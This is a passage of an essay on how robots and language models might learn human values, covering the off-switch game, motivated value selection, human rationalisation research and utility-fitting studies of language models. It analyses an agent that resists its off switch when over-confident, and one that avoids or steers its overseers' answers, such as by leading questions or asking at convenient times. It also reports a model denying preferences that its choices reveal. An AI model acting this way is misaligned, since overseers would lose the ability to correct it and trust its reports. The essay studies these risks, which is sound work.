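where θ stands for whatever the human cares about. The human learns θ at the start of the game, and it never changes. The robot begins with only a probability for each possible θ, and revises these as it sees what the human does. So the robot is trying from the beginning to earn a reward that it can't yet calculate.

Both players gain when the robot understands θ, so the human has a reason to teach it. In one example, a woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

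Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot can tell that she prefers staples but not how slight the preference is, so it makes 90 of them, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own turn is worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But a robot that understands what she is doing will conclude that she likes the two about equally and make 50 of each, which are worth 50, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

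In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). An economist watching her might infer that she is exactly indifferent between paperclips and staples. The robot does better because it knows that her choice is partly a message to it. Standard methods assume that people act as though nobody were learning from them. Here that assumption leads to the wrong answer, even though she makes no mistakes.

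Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people showing a robot around a grid where some places were more rewarding than others. A demonstrator who detoured to visit several good places taught the robot more than one who went straight to the best place and stayed there. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues later found a much faster way to solve such games, described in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), that also works without assuming the human is perfectly rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the human still taught, and the robot did better for the human when it treated the human's behaviour as teaching.

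### Should the assistant order the cigarettes?

A robot in this position sometimes has a reason to ask before it acts. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person stop it. The smoker's shopping assistant has a similar choice between ordering cigarettes, leaving them out, and asking him.

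Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that he wants the cigarettes and a 30% chance that he is trying to stop. Ordering them is worth 10 to him if he wants them and −10 if he is trying to stop. Leaving them out is worth 0. Suppose also, for now, that he always answers correctly.

| | He wants them (70%) | He is trying to stop (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order without asking | 10 | −10 | 4 |
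| Leave them out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as he says | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The assistant should ask, although it already thinks that he probably wants the cigarettes. If U is the value of the order to him, asking beats the better of the other two options by

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

The first term is what he would lose on average if the assistant never ordered cigarettes, and the second is what he would lose if it always did. Here they are 7 and 3, so asking gains 3. By the same reasoning, a robot has a motive to leave its off switch alone. If a sensible person wants to stop it, it was probably about to do something bad for that person, which it was trying to avoid.

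Questions are also a nuisance. If each one is a loss of 1 for him, the assistant should ask as long as its confidence that he wants cigarettes is between 10% and 90%. Outside that range, it should do what it thinks he wants.

He may also answer wrongly. Let p be the assistant's confidence that he wants the cigarettes, and let r be the chance that he answers correctly, whether or not he wants them. If we ignore the nuisance, asking is now worth 10(p + r − 1), while ordering without asking is worth 10(2p − 1). When p is above one half, asking is better only if r is greater than p, meaning that he is more likely than the assistant to be right about what he wants.

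Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, but they reach a similar conclusion. A robot that is certain what a person wants will defer only to a person who never makes mistakes. They think this is sometimes right, because it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also warns that a robot has less reason to let itself be switched off if it is too sure of a person's wishes and knows the person to be irrational.

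Though the smoker is an adult and not a toddler, an assistant might decide, perhaps rightly, that he can't be trusted about cigarettes. But if it had learnt his values using wrong assumptions about his mistakes, it could be just as confident and entirely wrong, and it would then have no reason to ask the one question that might correct it. Watching him for longer would not necessarily reveal the error, as the diner example showed.

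### Does he know what he wants?

The human in the cooperative game knows θ, but the smoker may not know theirs, and Huck did not know his. He would probably have asked a helpful robot to take Jim to the slave hunters, then lied about smallpox a few minutes later to send the robot away.

When the assistant asks "Shall I order cigarettes?", the game treats the smoker's answer as a report of something he already knew. But he will probably think about his cough and the price, and may make up his mind only as he answers. The question has then made him take up the first-person standpoint. Asking has an important advantage over watching here, because if he decides against the cigarettes, he does so for reasons he recognises. His answer is also a better reason to leave them out of the order than a forecast that he will soon regret them.

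His answer can depend on when the assistant asks, though. He might say yes on his coffee break and no on Sunday evening, even if he thinks it through properly both times. The game has only one θ, so at least one of these answers must count as a mistake, but the game doesn't determine which.

### A learner that would rather not know

An assistant that can choose when to ask may be able to choose what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an example named after Eddie Izzard's "Cake or Death" comedy sketch. An agent thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to value. It can either make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it starts.

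Suppose the agent has worked out that they will say "cake". If it asks, it will become certain that cake is right and bake one, which scores 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided and cause three deaths, which score 1.5 because its divided values count each death as one half. So it prefers not to ask. If it could make three cakes but only one death, it would strongly prefer to ask, and would give up something to make sure it could.

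The agent's mistake is to treat the answer as changing what is right, instead of as evidence about what was already right. An ordinary learner that is sure it will hear tomorrow that it rained in Paris already believes that it rained. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each value later must equal the probability it gives that value now. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must therefore value cake already, and gains nothing by avoiding the programmers.

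This rule is not quite enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is which, and expects the programmers to say that whichever is harder to make is the right one. It still considers cake and death equally likely to be right, so it satisfies the rule. But hearing the answer would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it would rather not hear it. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact the agent might learn, such as that cakes are harder to make.

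Armstrong lists ways a capable agent could steer the answers it gets. It could ask leading questions, pick the people most likely to agree, or wait until they were tired. A shopping assistant that could easily order cigarettes but didn't know how to help people quit might learn to ask smokers what they want during a coffee break, when they are likely to want a cigarette.

Defenders of the cooperative game have a good reply. In the game, θ is fixed before the robot acts, and the smoker's answers are only evidence about it. An assistant that knows he says yes to everything at the coffee break learns nothing from his yes, and one that doesn't know this has no reason to wait for the break. The problem arises when designers define his values as whatever he says, or otherwise let them depend on what the assistant does.

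The reply works for the game, but the smoker's values are not fixed. If the assistant delivers a carton every week, he may smoke more and, within a year, no longer want to quit. An assistant with a fixed θ can't represent that change. If its designers let θ vary, they must decide whether it should serve the values he had when they installed it or the values he has now. If it serves whatever he comes to want, it has a reason to steer him towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

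### Where the wish to help comes from

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* sets out three principles for a robot of this kind. Its only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them ultimately from human behaviour. The robot can't acquire that objective by watching people. However long it watches, it learns only what they want, which gives it no reason to act unless it already wants to help. In a small game, designers supply this motive by writing down the payoffs, while developers of language models try to instil it through training.

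Writing the motive down is much harder if a machine builds its own picture of the world. Byrnes imagines a robot watching someone soak lentils. If the robot had learnt everything from scratch, it would have only unlabelled patterns, and someone would have to find the ones that stood for the cook and the cook's goal. People who write about value learning often assume instead that the programmers have told the robot what a human being is and which movements are deliberate actions. If the programmers did supply a ready-made model of a human being, the robot might apply it to teddy bears and look after them in ways that harm people, or it might ignore the model and understand people as it would any other complicated machine.

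The programmers could avoid some of this by treating each keystroke as a deliberate action, which would give the robot a clear record of what the person does. The robot would still need to infer from the typing what the person wants, and to care about it.

Byrnes suspected in 2021 that human social instincts might contain a solution, since a three-year-old who sees a seven-year-old do something often wants to do exactly the same. His later essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, develops this into a tentative plan for brain-like AI. It describes two rewards that he thinks are innate in people. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is thinking well of you. He suggests that a machine could develop Sympathy Reward by watching many videos, but not Approval Reward, because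 the people in the videos aren't thinking about the machine. To develop Approval Reward, it would have to talk to live people who could judge it. For either reward, programmers would first have to build the machine to find other people's feelings rewarding.

Byrnes wants both because he thinks sympathy alone would be disastrous. A powerful machine that cared only about making people feel good might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. People who want approval also come to take pride in being a certain sort of person, such as an honest one, and Byrnes hopes that a machine could come to care about its own honesty in a similar way. It would then have the first-person attitude that a machine could not learn from the video of Alice and Bob.

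But a machine that wants the approval of a man named Hugh will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, since Hugh reacts to how it comes across. Byrnes therefore prefers a route that begins with something the machine already enjoys. His analogy is a man who loves wine, comes to admire other people who know about it, and ends up proud of being a connoisseur. A machine that hated being confused might similarly come to take pride in working out what is true and telling people. Byrnes admits that nobody who knew about algorithms but not about human beings would propose anything so roundabout, and he isn't sure the pride would last in a machine far more powerful than the people around it.

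## People who adopt the goals their past actions suggest

People can also come to value something by inferring from their own actions that they already do. Suppose the lift breaks down in Nadia's building, and for a month she carries an elderly neighbour's shopping up to the fifth floor because he asked and she didn't like to refuse. After the lift is repaired, she still knocks on his door every Thursday. She wonders why, decides that she must care about him, and starts to think about how he is getting on.

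An observer with a record of those Thursdays could have drawn the same conclusion. It might have been wrong at the time, since she may only have been polite. But she now seems to care about him, partly because she interpreted her own behaviour. If people often acquire values this way, an inferred value can sometimes become a person's own.

### A goal to fit the behaviour

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in 2022 that people get many of their values this way. His essay *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* calls the idea FIAT, for "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos" (a telos is a goal).

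The process starts with behaviour that has no goal behind it, such as flinching from a burn or a newborn's tendency to look at faces. The person interprets this behaviour as the work of a coherent agent, works out what such an agent would be trying to do, and adopts that as a goal. They then pursue it more deliberately, which gives them new behaviour to interpret, and the process repeats. People may also interpret their parents and leaders this way and adopt the goals they infer. Benson-Tilsen compares this to inverse reinforcement learning on oneself, in which people construct a reward that would explain their past behaviour and then train themselves on it.

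An agent that does whatever it predicts it will do can only repeat its past behaviour, but an agent that adopts a goal can find new ways to pursue it. Once Nadia cares about her neighbour, she may phone a doctor for him, even if she has never done so before.

One of Benson-Tilsen's examples is a well-known persuasion technique. People who have agreed to display a small sign are much more likely to agree later to put a big, ugly one with a similar message in their front yard. Perhaps they take the small sign to mean that the cause matters to them. Another example is the fear of death. People avoid pain, illness, loneliness and helplessness, and death is like an extreme version of all of these, so they may come to see themselves as avoiding death. Likewise, someone who has spent years earning money to buy things may end up wanting money for its own sake.

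Benson-Tilsen admits that all these examples have other explanations. The persuasion technique sometimes backfires, because people who have done one good deed can feel entitled to do something bad. Infants take a special interest in snakes, and perhaps 40% of adults say they are afraid of them. A child might interpret this interest as a sign that snakes are dangerous, but could equally conclude that they are good to eat. Infants also take a special interest in human faces, without learning to fear them. Benson-Tilsen quotes a colleague's remark that "interpretation needs a criterion", and wonders what the hypothesis would fail to explain.

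The hypothesis that people adopt the goals their past actions suggest is hard to test. Someone who has adopted generosity as a goal should keep giving when nobody is watching. Someone who only wants to look generous has less reason to, but may still give for fear of getting caught. One commenter suggests looking for people who pursue a complicated goal that neither their own past nor the people around them would suggest. Courtship may be an example, since people first do it without any record of it to interpret, though they could be imitating others. Benson-Tilsen replies that smaller instincts, such as enjoying someone's company, might already have suggested the larger goal. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

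### Invented reasons

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a related idea, self-perception theory, according to which people often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they do. But Bem thought this changes only what people believe about their attitudes. On his view, Nadia would have formed an opinion about her feelings, but the feelings themselves might not have changed.

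Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that the attitudes themselves change. In what he calls rationalisation, people act, then make up beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible. They often go on to adopt them. Cushman thinks this is useful on average, though psychologists usually regard it as a failing.

His explanation is that instincts, habits and social norms influence much of what people do. These don't work by reasoning, but natural selection, experience and cultural evolution have shaped them, so they contain information about what tends to work. A crawling infant pulls back from a steep drop by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then makes sense of its reaction by adopting that belief, it learns something true from the instinct.

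Cushman describes the inference with Bayes's rule:

$$P(d,b\mid a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid d,b)\,P(d,b)$$

Here a is the action, and d and b are the desires and beliefs that might explain it. An explanation is more probable if it would have made the action likely and was plausible to begin with. Suppose a woman who knows nothing about venom jumps back from a snake. Beforehand, she thought there was a 30% chance that snakes were dangerous. She assumes a sensible person would jump back 90% of the time if they were dangerous and 10% of the time if they weren't. Her jump then raises her estimate to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. The belief that snakes shoot crossbows would explain her jump just as well, but it remains improbable because it was implausible to begin with.

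Her calculation gets the cause of the jump wrong, because instinct would have made her jump whatever she believed. It still leads her towards the truth, because natural selection shaped the instinct in a world where many snakes were dangerous.

She also gains some flexibility. Among the indigenous people of Fiji, it is taboo for pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A mother who avoids it only because of the taboo has learned one rule. If she concludes that the seafood is dangerous, she can also work out that she shouldn't give it to her baby or to someone who is ill.

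Cushman uses "useful" to mean useful for biological fitness, and he leaves it to philosophers to decide whether that is the kind of improvement they want. It often won't be. For example, Huck's town had a norm of returning people who had escaped from slavery, and a boy who obeyed it could have made sense of his obedience by coming to value the rights of slave owners.

Cushman also predicts that people will ignore an action they can easily dismiss as a mistake. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake probably won't conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. Cushman leaves open how people decide which actions to dismiss. Each morning, for example, the smoker could treat the packet as evidence that he wants to smoke or dismiss it as a lapse.

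### Two objections

In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that people rationalise mainly to protect their reputations. They cite evidence that people rationalise less when they have acted in private, and experiments in which people who had to justify their choices made worse choices but ones they expected others to criticise less. In one experiment, having to give reasons made people in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to. It would be odd for the effect to depend so much on the audience if the purpose of rationalisation were to improve people's decisions.

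Altay and Mercier also argue that people stick to the reasons they invent because giving someone a reason is a kind of commitment, and people lose credibility if they don't live up to it. If Nadia tells a friend that she visits her neighbour because she cares about him, she may keep visiting to avoid looking insincere.

Cushman accepts that reputation is part of the explanation, but he mentions experiments in which a choice changed the preferences of monkeys and of people who couldn't remember what they had chosen. Reputation doesn't easily explain either result. However, both experiments predate a serious statistical objection to this kind of research, which appeared in 2010.

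Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach object to Cushman's treatment of habits. If you switch on the light out of habit as you enter a dark room, you do want to see and you do believe that the switch works. You already had those reasons, so you don't have to invent them afterwards. If they are right, some people who seem to be inventing a value are really rediscovering an old one. Nadia might have liked her neighbour from the first week and been too busy with the bags to notice.

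### Toasters and radios

Jack Brehm introduced the standard experiment in 1956. People rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and then rate all the items again. On average, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's falls. Researchers measure the "spread", which is the change in the chosen item's rating minus the change in the rejected item's.

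According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, this happens because people feel uncomfortable when their actions don't fit their attitudes, and so adjust their attitudes. Bem would say that people notice they chose the radio and infer that they like it.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the spread could appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are imprecise. A woman might like the radio slightly more than the toaster but rate them the same at first.

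| | How much she likes it | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Toaster | 50 | 55 | 50 |

She chooses the radio because she actually likes it more. Her second ratings are likely to be closer to the truth, because she is unlikely to make the same errors twice. With the ratings in the table, the spread is 5 − (−5) = 10, although her liking for each item did not change.

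To test this, Chen and Risen had people rate everything twice before choosing. The choice couldn't have affected ratings already given, yet there was still a spread. According to *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, this spread did not differ from the spread in the usual order. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) complained that researchers kept publishing studies with the old design without addressing the problem.

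*Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* (Lee and Holyoak, 2021) cites several later studies that addressed this by comparing the two orders. These studies found a significantly larger spread when people chose after the first rating and before the second. Choosing can plausibly explain only the difference between the two orders.

In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided the problem in another way, by tricking people into believing they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People then liked the destination they thought they had chosen more than they had before. Since they hadn't really chosen, their supposed choice couldn't have revealed a preference they already had. *When Flexibility Is Stable* notes that Risen and Chen recognised this as a valid way round their objection.

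This is good evidence for the process that Benson-Tilsen and Cushman describe, because these people could interpret only a belief about what they had done. It is less clear that they acquired a new value, since liking Greece a little more is very different from caring about a neighbour.

### Values that shift during the choice

People may also change what they value while they are still choosing. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, asked 178 people to rate 100 snacks from 1 to 100, choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and then rate them all again. One group chose in the usual way. Another rated both snacks in each pair on sliders, then clicked on the one they preferred. A third group only moved the sliders, and the snack they rated higher counted as their choice.

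| Group | Spread during the choice | Spread at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a snack | not measured | 2.1 |
| Rated both, then clicked | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Rated both, with no click | 6.5 | 2.2 |

Lee and Holyoak used simulations to rule out Chen and Risen's explanation. The ratings moved apart while people were choosing, then partly back together by the final round straight afterwards. Some of the 6.5 may just be emphasis, since people in that group had no other way to show which snack they wanted. But the group that could click showed the same pattern.

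In about a fifth of choices between snacks that people had first rated within ten points of each other, they picked the one they had rated lower, and by the end they rated it higher. Lee and Holyoak think that people refine their estimates of the options as they deliberate, and that this helps them decide. Larger shifts during a choice went with faster, more confident decisions.

This complicates the evidence for self-interpretation. Bem and Cushman both start with something a person has already done, but these people's ratings had shifted before they confirmed a choice. In Lee and Holyoak's 2021 experiments, ratings shifted in a similar way even without a choice, after tasks such as judging how alike two snacks were. So part of the effect that Brehm found probably comes from thinking about the options, as people are supposed to do when they deliberate.

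The 2021 experiments also showed that people's reasons can shift. Participants rated each snack overall and for pleasure and nutrition, and after choosing they saw the snack they had picked as both more pleasurable and more nutritious. Someone might reasonably discover while choosing that they would enjoy the nuts more than the biscuits, but picking the nuts doesn't make them more nutritious. People who check a choice against their reasons may be using reasons that the choice has already influenced.

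### Defending the wrong photograph

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of the switches. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

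Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether these explanations have lasting effects, which some of the explanations Nisbett and Wilson heard from shoppers may not have had. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, they asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues and secretly reversed some of the answers. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the issues again a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had also had to give arguments for the false answers.

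How long such changes last probably depends on what people do next. Lee and Holyoak cite evidence that the shifts people make during a decision may shrink within ten days, or within fifteen minutes if they do other tasks in between. But Sharot and colleagues reported in 2012 that people's choices still had detectable effects more than two years later. A person who has thought of arguments for an opinion can go back to them, which may be why giving arguments made such a difference in the political study.

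This is a problem for anyone who wants to check an inferred value by asking the person about it. Suppose a shopping assistant had told Nadia in the first week that she cared about her neighbour. She might have looked for reasons to agree, found some, and come to care about him. Her agreement a month later wouldn't show that the assistant had been right in the first week.

### Learning what one values from how it feels

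John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also work on AI alignment, agree that people learn about their values, but think the evidence comes from feelings. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they propose that people have beliefs about what they value and revise those beliefs based on the reward they feel, much as they revise beliefs about anything else. On this view, Nadia should pay less attention to how often she goes upstairs and more to how she feels when she gets there.

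Wentworth and Lorell compare a person's values to an imaginary object in a computer-generated video. The object doesn't exist outside the video, but viewers can still notice a scratch on it and expect the scratch to be there later. It is real enough to learn about because treating the images as pictures of one object is the simplest way to predict them. Wentworth and Lorell think a person's values are real in this sense if one consistent set of values is the simplest way to account for the rewards that person feels. They accept that people's rewards might not fit any such pattern.

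Wentworth and Lorell use this to distinguish changing your values from changing your mind about them. Someone who has a child may start to find different things rewarding and go on doing so for years, which is a change in values. But someone who thinks they want power may feel unexpectedly squeamish when they have to step on other people to get it. If they would have felt the same at any earlier time, they have only corrected a mistaken belief about their values. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as a fault in the signal, like a television screen that suddenly turns blue.

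One reply is that people's values often just change. The person who wanted power can only use their present feelings to imagine how they would have felt at twenty. Perhaps at twenty they would have happily mistreated people to get power. Calling the change a discovery assumes there was already a fact about how much they valued power, and often there may not have been.

A commenter makes a similar point about drugs. Some people think a drug has hijacked their feelings, but others say it is awesome and plan to take it again. The commenter thinks the difference is whether the idea of themselves pursuing the drug seems good to them. If the commenter is right, people decide which feelings to trust partly based on what they already endorse.

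Wentworth's later essay *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) describes the relevant feeling as the "yumminess" of imagining something. One reader objects that helping sick friends is among their considered values, but driving over with the groceries is mostly annoying and not at all yummy. Another describes a twelve-year-old who loves a style of clothes because older teenagers wear it. Wentworth answers that she values the style if it appeals to her in itself, but not if she only wants people to like her. He also accepts that ideas people absorb from others can become part of their values once those ideas trigger the right feelings, so he agrees that people can acquire values as well as discover them.

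Feelings are evidence. If Nadia dreads every Thursday and feels better only once she has left, she should doubt that she enjoys her neighbour's company. She might still care about him, as the reader with the groceries cares about sick friends.

### What Nadia does with the idea

Nadia's visits could have several explanations. She may care about her neighbour, be in the habit of going, or dislike being alone in her flat on Thursdays. Whichever explains her past visits, she still has to decide what to do next Thursday, and she can ask which of these aims, if any, is worth having.

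When she asks that, she will probably think about him. He lives alone, his eyesight is getting worse, and he likes to complain about the council to someone who will laugh. These are reasons to visit. Her record of visits made her think about him, but it isn't itself a reason to go.

If she holds the value, those reasons will affect decisions that have nothing to do with Thursdays. She might read his post to him, or check on him during a heatwave. If, like the smoker who lives by his assistant's report, she has only accepted a description of herself as someone who cares about him, she may keep knocking every Thursday but not think to knock on a Monday when his curtains stay closed.

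Some of her reasons may exist only because of what she has already done. Her neighbour may have come to rely on her and stopped asking his daughter for help. That is a good reason to keep going, or at least to warn him before she stops. Acting on that reason is different from thinking she must go because she has already spent every Thursday for a year on this.

She should also be able to reject the interpretation. She might think it over and decide that she went upstairs because her own flat was so quiet, and that she would rather join a choir. Moran's patient couldn't do this with her sense of betrayal. But what someone concludes in one afternoon needn't be final. Huck's concern for Jim was sounder than the arguments he used against it. A value should tend to give way when the reasons for it turn out to be bad, but it needn't give way to every argument.

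A comment on *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* describes how people revise a value. Someone who thinks "you shouldn't do that to me" finds it easy to conclude "I shouldn't do that to you". In time they notice that they reason like this and turn it into the principle that people shouldn't treat others in ways they wouldn't want to be treated. The principle gains support because it makes sense of their other beliefs, such as that lying and stealing are wrong. When it gives a bad answer, they try to improve it. The commenter compares this to testing a scientific hypothesis, and thinks that describing the whole process as adopting goals is contrived.

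Cushman makes a similar comparison with reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Someone using it starts with judgments they already make, as Nadia starts with her visits, but may give up some of those judgments.

It doesn't seem to matter much if a value began with a mistake. A participant in the political study might learn that the experimenters had reversed an answer, look again at their own arguments for the new answer, and find them convincing. The opinion would then be theirs. If their only argument for it was that they thought they had always believed it, they would have good reason to drop it.

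Nadia may also have been wrong about why she kept going upstairs. But if she cares about her neighbour and he tells her he would rather have his Thursdays to himself, she will stop going.

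## Language models: values read from choices and values trained in

Nadia could work out what her Thursday visits meant to her by thinking about her neighbour. It is much less clear what a language model does when someone asks what it values. The model starts as a program that predicts how text will continue. Developers then train it further, partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. It will choose between options and give reasons, but it produces both the choice and the reasons as text, perhaps without anything we would call deciding.

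Researchers have studied language models much as economists study shoppers. They collect a model's choices, look for values that would explain them, and check whether those values predict anything else.

### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, questioned 23 models about 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. In each prompt, they described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked every question several times and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

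They then looked for one set of utilities that would account for the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility and a variance, which allows for wavering. The model should then choose one outcome over another with probability

$$\Phi(d/s)$$

Here d is the first outcome's average utility minus the second's, s is the square root of the sum of their variances, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If a parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, then d and s are both 1, and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time, which is Φ(1).

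These utilities predicted the choices of more capable models better. The largest models had cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the triples that the researchers sampled. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity.

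The most widely discussed results are exchange rates. For each kind of good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity. Suppose a is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese ones. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. They report roughly this rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They also found that GPT-4o ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and they note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

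GPT-4o does not avow the values fitted to its choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, mainly because the models rank outcomes consistently. But consistent ranking does not by itself show that someone values what they rank highly, since a person could rank 500 outcomes consistently by how cheerful the descriptions sound.

### How steady are the answers?

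*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparisons on GPT-4o, using two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model favoured some countries' citizens over others, as before. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries came out exactly equal.

This is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-4o thinks one Japanese life is worth ten American ones. If you forced someone to choose which of two strangers to save, they might lean one way for reasons they hardly noticed, and it would be unfair to say that they thought the other stranger worth less. But the neutral answers don't settle the matter either. Models learn in training to say that everyone's life matters equally, and Brown would have given the neutral answer too, despite her hiring record. We would learn more by watching how the model ranks applications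 for disaster relief when nobody has mentioned nationality.

Other changes that should not matter can also change the answers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, some models gave the same answer in fewer than a tenth of cases. Recasting the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating 18 dilemmas into English reversed between two and six of each model's choices.

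Researchers usually treat such inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, show that noise can't fully explain it. If a model with one ranking and random errors usually chose A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as reliably as it made either of those choices. Seven open models broke this rule too often for random error to explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. In dilemmas about a runaway car, for example, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

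Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent. For example, a model that uses the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Such mixtures often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. Describing the choices in the moral dilemmas took the equivalent of one ranking for one model and nearly five for another.

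They attribute this to models learning from millions of writers with incompatible values. However, they also asked the models which of two cities had more people, and explaining one model's answers took nearly five rankings too. Conflicting values can hardly account for that. The model probably had several rough ways of guessing, and the same could be true of its moral choices.

### What models say and what they choose

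*Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a model's stated preferences as the general principles it endorses, and its revealed preferences as the decisions it makes in detailed scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues, however, class the forced choices in their own study as mainly stated preferences, because the model never receives what it chooses.

The gap between a model's stated rankings of values and its choices depends partly on which answers researchers permit. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), letting models answer "no preference" when comparing abstract values brings their stated rankings much closer to their forced choices in detailed scenarios, because it removes comparisons on which they have no firm view. But if models may also stay neutral in the scenarios, many do so almost every time, and the match disappears.

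Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, which also had fewer cycles in their preferences.

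The models also had to choose which of two questions to answer. A question whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking scored about 310 points lower on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings, than an otherwise similar question. When offered the two, the models would choose the unwelcome one about one time in seven. An assistant that avoided such questions might never lie and still leave people without the answers they most needed.

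Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, much like economists' narrow sense of the word. The models most preferred questions that the researchers had written to elicit the kind of text models produce when told to write whatever they like. The researchers call this seeking leisure. A simpler possibility is that the models pick questions that lead to the text they are already most likely to write. A person who agrees to alphabetise 160 names also gives up part of an afternoon, but it is unclear what a model gives up by doing a long, dull task.

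Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared models' statements with their choices in medical diagnosis. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of a disease and separately chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers inferred the relative penalties for a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the choices, and asked the model what penalties it would use.

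If we leave out deferral, a model that considers a missed disease ten times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it does so only above 25%, it is acting as though a missed disease were three times as bad. The models generally reported a higher ratio than their decisions implied. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the values it reported matched 24% of its decisions, which is worse than picking among the three options at random. Values that the researchers fitted to those same decisions matched 82%. The fitting gave them an advantage, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

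When the researchers added a probability to the prompt, the models became more decisive, and even the costs fitted to their choices changed considerably. Similarly, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the models' choices in games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money a model would end up with.

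### Do these preferences affect anything else?

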